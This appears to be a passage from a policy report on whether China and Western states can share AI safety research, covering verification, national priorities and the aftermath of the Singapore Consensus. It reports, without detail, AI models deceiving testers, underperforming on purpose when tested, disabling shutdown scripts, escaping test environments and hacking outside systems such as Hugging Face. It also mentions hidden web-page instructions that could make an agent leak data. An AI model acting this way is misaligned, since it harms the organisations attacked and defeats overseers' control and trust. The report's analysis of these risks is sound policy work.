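A partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool, so Bucknall and colleagues recommend open development and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. For hardware, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls for openly published designs for security features, and a way to scan a finished chip to check that its layout matches the design. The scan is essential because a factory might not follow the published design. Companies, intelligence agencies or entrants in a public contest would then try to defeat the system. Checking a few chips this way is much easier than checking the thousands in a data centre.

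Simple instruments need less of this. Kimpson assumes that the verifier owns the current probe, so each state could build its own from a common design and compare the readings. Using several methods also helps. If three methods each missed 20% of violations independently, all three would miss the same violation only 0.8% of the time. That figure would not hold if all three relied on a component that one side had tampered with.

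Openness also has a drawback, because anyone who knows exactly how a detector works can practise evading it. Kimpson did not test his detector against an operator who adapts in this way, so his detection rates are probably optimistic for inspections between rival states. But rivals could hardly use a secret detector, because the inspected side would never agree to a device it could not examine.

### Who does the work and who pays

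Chinese and Western scientists have agreed that this research is worth doing, but there is little sign that they do it together. At the second Singapore conference, contributors from both sides backed hardware that could prove what computing is taking place. Scientists who met in Venice in 2024, some of them Chinese, proposed international funds for verification research. No joint Chinese–Western prototype seems to have appeared. Kimpson works in Australia, Liu and Sharma work at American universities, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* comes from researchers at American and British institutions. American and Chinese researchers often co-write papers on other subjects, so distance and language cannot be the main obstacles.

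Some funders of this research have other aims. Liu and Sharma did their work at Microsoft Research to make machine-learning results easier to reproduce. The British government's research agency ARIA, in its *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals*, invited bids for open-source verification tools for use in dealings between AI agents. Such tools might be adapted to verify promises between states, although they would need much stronger protection against tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests funding from AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the American military's research agency. It also suggests voluntary trials by companies as a first step.

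The most prominent request for government support came from AI companies' staff, who published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories argued that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The statement doesn't specify which tools, but a slowdown would be hard to sustain if nobody could verify it.

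O'Callahan (2026), defending the statement on his blog, answered the objection that China would never cooperate. He thinks control over AI is as much in the Chinese government's interest as in anyone's, and that verification would have to build trust on both sides. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* cautions that both governments have to be open to a deal before enforcement matters. That is true, but the research takes years, and governments that wait to start it until they want an agreement may have no way to check it.

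OpenAI endorsed the idea and said it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", thezvi reports. American leadership may be the quickest way to get funding, but it could defeat the purpose if Chinese engineers don't see the tools until they are finished.

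## Do China and Western states want the same safety research?

Joint research on verification, or on any other safety topic, needs two governments that want the result. China and Western states want research on largely the same topics. Officials in Beijing, Washington, London and Brussels all worry that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and all want better ways to test for this. They agree less about what the research is for, and their aims are nearly opposite on political content and the control of chips.

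Official documents show only roughly whether China and Western states want the same safety research. Governments publish many lists of risks but few research budgets, and a ministry may list a risk without ever funding research on it.

### Chinese priorities

The most detailed official Chinese list of risks is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) dates the release to 14 September 2026. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 came out in 2024 and 2025.

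Much of the list would look familiar to a Western safety researcher. TC260 says that deep-learning systems reason opaquely, which makes it hard to predict their outputs, trace faults and decide who is responsible. It also warns that neural networks may perform worse or make wrong decisions when conditions change or someone interferes with them. Researchers in interpretability and robustness are trying to solve these problems.

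TC260's passage on unexpected behaviour closely resembles the Singapore Consensus. It warns that models may deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities, refuse instructions or take system privileges without permission. It mentions reports that some models disabled a shutdown script and that others deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested. Some models reportedly broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 doesn't name these models, but this sounds like the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

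TC260 criticises both open-weight and closed models. It says that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also says that a closed model's developer designs the safeguards alone and that outsiders can hardly audit them. The criticism of closed models also suits China's industry, because China's leading developers mostly release open-weight models and their American competitors mostly don't.

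*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, but found its remedy unsatisfying because it only asked for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next. Version 2.0 was more specific about weapons, telling developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists almost the same technique, filtering training data, as an area of mutual interest. This is one of the few cases where a Chinese official text and the scientists' agenda ask for the same specific measure.

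The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it with NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk, but they expect China to turn its framework into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a draft plan for standards four months after version 1.0. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. China has since begun drafting a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Each new standard needs tests, so the framework creates demand for research even though it contains no budget.

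In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under China's internet regulator, says that the country still lacks routine specialist testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of safety guardrails. Western institutes also work on all three.

It is harder to tell how much the loss of human control worries Beijing compared with other risks. Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer could not tell from the text how the Communist Party ranked them. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but made this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

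That ranking may already be out of date. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. That month the regulator also raised the combination of AI and biology, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

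Evidence of Chinese public money for this research is thinner. The National Natural Science Foundation, the main funder of basic science, has a major programme on explainable and generalisable AI methods, which covers interpretability. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for more research spending and for AI that is safer and easier to interpret. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the Shanghai conference describes the plan's safety proposals as detailed but says it is unclear how they would be carried out. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for stronger AI governance and list AI among the fields where China needs more national security capacity, but they set out no programme of safety research.

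China also has a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris summit in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). That July the association hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. Holding a plenary costs much less than running a laboratory, and it is weak evidence of what research the association will support.

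### American, British and European priorities

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a research programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness against attack. DARPA would lead it with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan also directs CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

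In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects mandatory licensing. Early access would help government testers, but the scheme is more a way to screen products than a research programme.

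Britain has the clearest public research programme of the four. The AI Security Institute's 2025 agenda covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, systems that act on their own, and AI's influence on people. It also covers remedies, such as better safeguards, control and alignment. In July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that pays outside researchers to work on alignment through fields as different as interpretability and game theory.

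The European Union's main research programme, Horizon Europe, has paid for work on robust and transparent AI since its first calls in 2021, before most officials had thought about frontier models. In 2025 the EU's AI Office added a tender of about €9 million for help assessing the newer risks, with separate lots for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The AI Office needs these assessments because the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

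### Topics by country

In the table, "funded" means that a public or state-affiliated body pays for research or testing, or does it with its own staff. "Named" means that an official text calls for the work or lists the risk. Even if the table shows that a programme has no separate item for a topic, the same government may support that topic elsewhere.

| Topic | China | United States | Britain | European Union |
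|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Funded, by the science foundation | Named, in the Action Plan | Funded, by the Alignment Project | Funded, as transparency, by Horizon Europe |
| Robustness | Named, in Framework 3.0 | Named, in the Action Plan | Funded, as research on safeguards | Funded, by Horizon Europe |
| Loss of control | Named, in Framework 3.0 | Named, as "AI control" | Funded, as control and alignment | Funded, by the AI Office tender |
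| Biological risk | Named, in Framework 2.0 | Funded, as tests by CAISI | Funded, as tests by the institute | Funded, by the tender |
| Cyber risk | Funded, as a think tank's tests of coding models | Funded, as tests by CAISI; also the 2026 order | Funded, as tests by the institute | Funded, by the tender |
| Content security | Named, and a national standard covers it | Absent under that name, but CAISI tests Chinese models for party views | Funded for crimes such as child abuse imagery | Funded in part, as harmful manipulation |
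| Open-weight models | Named, as a source of risk | Named, as something to promote | Funded, including work on data filters | No separate item in the tender |
| Claims verification | Named, as outside checks on companies | Named, as location checks on exported chips | Funded, as ARIA's tools for AI agents | No separate item in the tender |

The table may understate China's willingness to fund safety research, because most of the Chinese entries come from a governance framework, while the British and European entries come from research programmes, which exist to fund work. The topics are a better basis for comparison. Governments' priorities are similar in the first five rows and differ in the last three.

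Both governments also want to advance AI, which limits the other preferences they share. TC260 calls innovation the first priority of AI governance, and the American plan is mainly about winning a technological race. Neither government is likely to support safety research that its own companies believe would slow them down.

### Content security

China's binding rules on AI have mostly been about politically sensitive content. Sheehan and Singer call this the rules' core driver, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they don't expect the order to change. Chinese officials count regulating such content as safety work. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard that sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025.

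The 2024 rules that came before it show what such a standard requires. They list 31 risks, and the first group includes content that undermines state power or national unity. Developers must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

An American laboratory has the same statistical problem when it wants a model to refuse questions about nerve gas but still help with ordinary chemistry homework. The two filters would differ mainly in their training examples, which is why Guest and Williams were hesitant about sharing filters.

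A single product can raise both kinds of worry. In March 2026, two Chinese state bodies warned about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. According to AI Safety in China, the national cybersecurity response team was concerned about malicious plugins and about hidden instructions on web pages that could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security added that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. An American institute could fairly easily work with the response team on hidden instructions, but it would want to know what the ministry counts as misinformation.

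OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reports that Framework 3.0 also includes threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare" among the dangers of AI, and that American documents have no such items. American documents do lack items with those names, but the American government also tests models for political content. The Action Plan directed NIST to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, and CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did.

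Both governments therefore want tools that measure a model's political slant, and each would use them to find the slant the other prefers. Research on measuring bias in general could still serve both, but a shared list of correct answers seems impossible.

### National security and other differences of purpose

The American case for interpretability research is partly military. The Action Plan argues that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. Chinese officials could therefore see joint work on interpretability as help for the American armed forces. Some Americans want to keep safety research among allies because they fear that sharing it would similarly help China.

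Testers can assess biological risk with a content test, which checks whether a model writes something forbidden, or with an uplift study, which measures how much the model helps a user do dangerous work. A model that never names a pathogen but explains why a cell culture keeps dying could pass the content test and fail the uplift study. A Chinese laboratory and an American one could therefore both report that a model had passed its biological tests and mean different things.

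The Chinese and US governments' fears about cyber risk are partly about each other's models. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, and he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The US government wants CAISI to look for backdoors in Chinese models. Both governments would welcome a faster way to patch software but would be reluctant to explain how they test each other's models for weaknesses.

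The governments disagree less about open-weight models than one might expect. The Action Plan promotes American ones, and Chinese developers argue that defenders benefit when they can inspect and change a model. For example, Hugging Face investigated the July break-in with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. But researchers said that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, got out of a test environment at the British institute in August. Both governments have reason to want safeguards that survive retraining, though so far the Chinese government has written more about the danger and Britain has done more of the research.

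The sharpest conflict hidden by a shared label is over claims verification. The American plan proposes exploring features that report an advanced chip's location, so that officials can tell whether exported chips have ended up in China. Framework 3.0 counts export controls among the safety risks of AI because they can cut off supplies of chips, software and services. Location checks would therefore help to enforce controls that TC260 describes as a hazard. Chinese officials also favour a form of verification. In a report by the state broadcaster CCTV that CNR republished, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that the country combines companies' own assessments with outside checks and spot checks by regulators. Chinese bodies carry out these checks on Chinese companies, without foreign inspectors.

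The aims are closest on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control, so Beijing has its own reasons to care. The governments may prefer different remedies. Framework 2.0 suggested circuit breakers for extreme situations, and the May 2026 policy requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from bad behaviour by agents. Anthropic has called for independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed. All of these remedies would need better methods for detecting misbehaviour, a research problem the two countries could share without agreeing on which remedy is best.

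Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. Official talks fit his description. When the two governments agreed in May 2026 to restart their dialogue on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors. Rivals can easily agree on stopping terrorists, since neither side has to discuss its own models' faults. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety, which AI Safety in China took as a sign of interest in a wider agenda.

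### A comparison of 44 documents

Most of these comparisons rest on a few prominent texts. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) takes a more systematic approach, using 44 documents collected in April 2024. Of these, 30 are Chinese and 14 American, and they include laws, official guidance, company white papers and technical reports on new models. The paper excludes international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people.

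Researchers who read both languages went through the documents line by line and marked each passage about a type of risk or a way of governing AI, which gave them 430 quotations. Two of them then judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and discussed any cases where their judgments differed. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material matched, "moderate" meant that there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

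| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing interested parties together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; tests that imitate an attacker |
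| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Chinese and American documents agreed most on the ordinary qualities of a good product. Both described interpretability as a problem, but the American documents expressed more optimism about solving it, while the Chinese ones tended to treat opacity as built into the technology.

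Overlap on dangerous capabilities was rated "moderate" but varied a good deal by capability. It was quite strong for chemical and biological weapons, although TC260 mentioned such weapons in one draft of a 2024 standard and dropped the mention from a later one. A leading Chinese state research academy tested models on hazardous chemicals but classified the subject as content security, alongside gambling and pornography. Chinese documents contained little about AI that persuades people, and only a few mentioned the possibility of systems that copy themselves or evade oversight.

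The sample is lopsided. Companies supplied 48% of the Chinese quotations but 12% of the American ones, 85% of which came from the executive branch. The study therefore largely compares Chinese companies and regulators with the Biden administration. Much of the American material came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the paper appeared. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this and expect some continuity, for instance on technical standards and export controls. They also did not measure how consistently different readers would have marked the same passage, so the line between "moderate" and "weak" is partly subjective.

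If the study were repeated today, it would probably find more Chinese concern about dangerous capabilities. Framework 2.0 added a detailed passage on weapons in 2025. Version 3.0 describes models that deceive testers and resist shutdown, subjects that Siddiqui and colleagues found to be rare in China. American policy has moved towards cybersecurity and away from bias and privacy, so some of the earlier common ground may have shrunk.

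This would help explain why GCSP reached nearly the opposite conclusion in July 2026. Its article argues that the powers agree on little except four catastrophic risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control. The conclusions differ partly because the studies were done at different times and partly because their methods differed. GCSP was looking for a short list of shared fears, and it drew heavily on a report that advocates an international compact on those fears. Siddiqui and colleagues also looked at how each side understood a term, which is a stricter standard for agreement. Chinese and American officials can both fear biological misuse, as the article says, and still need long discussions before they could design a test together.

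Siddiqui and colleagues recommend dividing the topics among governments, standards bodies and companies. Governments would discuss how to test for capabilities that affect national security and how to keep advanced models from non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, and avoid national security. Companies would work on labelling AI-generated content. This division is sensible, but Siddiqui and colleagues warn that the topics countries agree on are not necessarily those where talks would do the most good. Two countries can easily agree on transparency for users, for example, because the stakes are low.

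### What researchers publish

Publications are a separate source of evidence, because scientists don't always follow their governments' lists. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which classifies research papers by subject, found that only about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. American institutions contributed to far more of the safety papers than Chinese institutions did.

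In Bucknall and colleagues' co-authorship figures, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign partners for American safety researchers. The figures count a paper once for each foreign country represented on it, so the shares for different countries cannot be added together to show how international the field is. For example, if 10 American papers had Chinese co-authors, another 5 had British co-authors and another 5 had both, China would be credited with 15 papers and Britain with 10, a total of 25 from only 20 papers.

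Bucknall and colleagues also left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their series ends before most of the research on chatbots and agents and before several of the newer restrictions on exchange with China. It shows that the two countries' safety researchers were used to working together, but not whether they still work together as much. Because the series starts from American papers, it also cannot show what share of Chinese safety research has an American co-author.

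Concordia AI is the main source on Chinese output. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months before May 2024, and identified 11 research groups behind a substantial portion of them. Concordia later estimated that output had grown. These counts don't show how China compares with the United States, because they cover only Chinese papers and use a narrower category than the co-authorship data.

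Chinese safety research covers subjects close to Western ones. In 2024 Concordia saw more Chinese work on making models forget dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on whether models seek power or are aware of themselves. Later issues of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, picked out papers on safer AI models for designing proteins and on measuring the risk that agents copy themselves. The issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covered papers on agent security and the inner workings of models. Several of these subjects would fit unchanged under the headings of the Singapore Consensus.

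But Concordia looks for papers on frontier risks, so its selection will naturally resemble a Western agenda. A count of everything Chinese researchers call AI safety would include much work on content filtering and might give a different impression. The selection does show that each of these subjects has Chinese specialists whom a foreign laboratory could approach. Some of them work on self-copying agents, yet a major state-affiliated think tank in China rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority, so a shared interest among scientists does not guarantee that their governments will fund the research.

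## What followed from the Singapore Consensus

Bengio and colleagues write that Singapore organised the 2026 conference to increase private and public investment in safety research, and they hope the result will also inform policy and encourage competitors to work together. Governments took steps toward all three goals after the first edition of the Singapore Consensus appeared in May 2025, though they might have taken most of them anyway.

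The table below grades the main events by their connection to the Consensus. "Caused" means the event would not have happened without the Consensus. "Cites" means someone involved mentioned the Consensus. "Later" means the event came afterwards and no link is established, though the Consensus may still have influenced it.

| Date | Event | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The writers of a survey of 53 experts criticise the first edition for not ranking its topics | Cites |
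| July 2025 | Britain launches the Alignment Project, worth about £15 million, and signs a $1 million research partnership with Canada | Later |
| May 2026 | American and Chinese leaders agree to launch a dialogue on AI | Later |
| May–July 2026 | The second Singapore conference meets and produces the revised edition | Caused |
| 21 September 2026 | The European Union and 20 countries sign a declaration on frontier AI | Later |
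| 25 September 2026 | The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | Later |
| 27 September 2026 | Singapore raises the idea of a UN framework convention | Later |
| 28 October 2026 | Singapore proposes a pilot for reporting AI incidents | Cites |

### The second conference

The clearest result of the first conference was a second one. All eight original planners returned, and the writers kept most of the first edition's structure and its procedure for revising drafts. Tegmark, who had helped coordinate the writing in 2025, served only on the steering committee this time.

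The US federal government again did not attend, and the 2026 list includes nobody from New York City's technology office, which had sent someone in 2025. AI developers gained a representative in the planning, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

Running the conference was a small joint project between rivals. The secretariat had four people from Singapore's IMDA, two from Concordia AI in Beijing and one from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation Tegmark represented on the committee. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI. They did work together, but on a text, and nobody had to show a foreign colleague an unreleased model or private test questions. The second conference is decent evidence that people found the first one worth their time, but weak evidence that they would do laboratory work together.

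### Money and research projects

Since the organisers wanted to drive investment, new funding would be the best sign of success. The executive summary and introduction of the 2026 edition describe a year of new capabilities and incidents, but do not attribute any grant, research programme or laboratory project to the first edition. The organisers had good reason to mention one if they knew of it, so the omission is slight evidence against a large effect. It is far from proof, because funders rarely explain where they got an idea.

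The order of dates is weak evidence that the Singapore Consensus influenced Britain's Alignment Project. Britain launched the project two or three months after the first edition, which is very little time to read an agenda, design a fund around it and find £15 million. The 2025 Consensus had also drawn on earlier work by the British institute, so any ideas that the fund and the Consensus share may well have come from the institute.

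Double-blind evaluation is a similar case. Singapore's AI safety institute, which knew the Consensus well, supplied some of the prompts for the 2026 double-blind test of Google's Gemini. But the institute and Google each had secrets to protect, which was reason enough to try the method even without the Consensus.

A grant call that named a Consensus topic would be better evidence of influence, as would a joint paper by two laboratories that said they had met at the conference. The 2026 edition should make such links easier to find, because it sorts the research under policy headings with section numbers that a funder could quote. Some influence would still be undocumented, because laboratories working separately on an item from the list would have no need to mention the Consensus.

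### The September declaration

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre initiated the declaration of 21 September 2026, which leaders adopted on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore among the first signatories. Neither the United States nor China signed. By late October, 11 more countries had endorsed the declaration, including France and Switzerland, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

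The declaration asks UN member states to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. It also makes requests that are closer to a research agenda. These include common standards, shared methods for reporting serious incidents, and access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation in every region. The signatories want companies to test systems before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.

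Most of these requests have a counterpart in the Singapore Consensus, but this is weak evidence of its influence because they were standard proposals by 2026. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024, for instance, had already asked for research on verification and for safety frameworks that states could compare.

The declaration also gives a more immediate cause, citing recent cases in which AI systems had gone rogue and warnings from leading scientists and executives. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests. The Straits Times mentions several recent initiatives on frontier AI from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UN's scientific panel on AI, but not the Consensus. A newspaper summary can leave things out, so the Consensus may have had some influence on the drafters, but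 the summer's incidents are enough to explain why leaders acted in September.

The declaration could not show whether rivals will share research, because the two main rivals have not signed it. Five of its first signatories (Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore) already worked together in the international network of AI safety institutes.

### Singapore's proposals at the United Nations

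Singapore's ministers spoke about AI safety repeatedly that autumn. On 24 September Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state for digital development, told a forum on Singapore-China ties that countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on some practical matters. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) reports three of them: evaluating dangerous capabilities more consistently, agreeing on when a result should trigger extra safeguards, and sharing information about incidents.

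Three days later Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that countries should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested that a new institution might set technical standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does, and carry out verification, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. He told reporters afterwards that it was too early to say whether a convention was needed.

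He suggested scientific cooperation as one starting point because it could go ahead even while governments disagreed about how to govern AI. Countries would work towards a shared understanding of what AI can do, develop comparable ways of testing it, and quickly report serious incidents to each other. His speech gave research a larger role than the declaration did.

The ministers could certainly have drawn on the Consensus, since their government hosted both conferences and the 2026 list of contributors includes someone from Tan's ministry. But Balakrishnan cited the UN's scientific panel, its Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a commission of the International Telecommunication Union as foundations for cooperation, probably because he was addressing the UN. His proposal can therefore be said only to have come after the Consensus, not to have resulted from it.

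A convention that includes the United States looks unlikely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. This objection might not apply to scientific exchange, since it is not regulation. But the American government had also declined to back the International AI Safety Report, which is not regulation either.

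### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China had agreed on a dialogue before the revised Consensus existed. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported in May 2026 that Trump and President Xi Jinping had decided in Beijing to launch one. In July, Bengio and colleagues urged the leaders of the AI powers to agree on sharing information and collaborating on research, but the talks were already scheduled by then. The 2025 edition came early enough to have influenced the decision, but analysts attributed the leaders' interest to shared fears of autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently made the cyber threat much more concrete.

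China's Commerce Ministry said that the first AI dialogue between China and the United States took place within a round of trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first in a new series, as officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that two economic officials, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, led the dialogue.

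After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither the Chinese account (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026) nor the American one (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026) mentions joint research.

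Expectations for the November round were a little closer to the Singapore agenda. 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, foresaw work on three subjects:

- a common way to classify and grade risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control
- rules for notifying each other of incidents, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report
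- a wider exchange in which China takes full part and more countries are heard

The first subject overlaps with the risk thresholds that both editions of the Consensus identify as an area of mutual interest. The two sides would need research on how to measure the relevant behaviour in order to set such thresholds well.

On the American side, Bessent expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This resembles the Brookings proposal to begin with risk assessment. In such an exchange, each side would describe what it already does. Officials might discover that their testers are stuck on the same problem, such as models that recognise when they are being tested, but they would still have to decide to work on it together.

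American experts expected less. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that they predicted a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents but no talks on technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

There is no confirmed account of the officials' November round of dialogue, so it is unclear whether it took place or whether they discussed research. UDN dated the round to 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. The round was separate from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, which lasted about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Some previews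 treated that meeting as the AI safety talks.

The Chinese summary of the leaders' own meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two men had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The reported agreement is broader than the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it concerns conduct and commits neither side to any research.

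### Shared incident reporting, from the Consensus to a pilot

Incident reporting appears in the official steps of autumn 2026 more often than any other Consensus priority, so it is the best place to look for any influence the Consensus had.

| Date | Who | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | First edition of the Consensus | Records and reports of serious incidents, so that everyone can learn from failures as aircraft makers do |
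| July 2026 | Second edition | Shared incident reporting as a need in every policy area, with a specific call for shared reports of serious cyber incidents |
| 21 September 2026 | Signatories of the declaration | Shared methods for reporting serious AI safety incidents |
| 25 September 2026 | United States and China | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| 27 September 2026 | Balakrishnan | Ways to report serious incidents quickly across borders |
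| 28 October 2026 | Prime Minister Lawrence Wong | A small pilot with common incident categories and secure exchange of information |

Wong made his proposal at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, which Stubb and Støre hosted to follow up on their declaration. He wanted interested countries to agree first on categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would learn what worked before considering anything larger. He pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures and near misses.

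The Straits Times reports that Wong called the Singapore Consensus a useful foundation. This is the strongest link between the Consensus and any of the autumn's official steps, but Wong did not say that the pilot came from the Consensus. He mentioned the Consensus, along with the UN's scientific panel, while arguing that countries should build on existing work in general.

Wong and the Singapore Consensus both compared AI with aviation, but people who argue for incident reporting nearly always do, so the similarity is weak evidence that he borrowed from it. Incident reporting was also under discussion earlier. Bucknall and colleagues discussed a common definition of an AI incident in April 2025, before the first edition of the Consensus came out, and Wong himself referred to existing reporting requirements.

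The timing suggests that the summer's incidents prompted Wong's proposal. He proposed the pilot almost 18 months after the idea appeared in the Consensus, but only about three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

Officials from Singapore's IMDA helped write the Consensus, so when Prime Minister Wong cites it, he is partly citing his own government. Singapore may have already wanted incident reporting and supported it in both the Consensus and Wong's speech. A citation from Norway or Kenya would be better evidence of the document's reach. Most likely, the incidents created the demand for reporting, and the Consensus gave Singapore a respectable text to cite, with Chinese and American names on it. Drafts of Wong's speech, or incident categories taken from the Consensus, could show that the document played a larger role.

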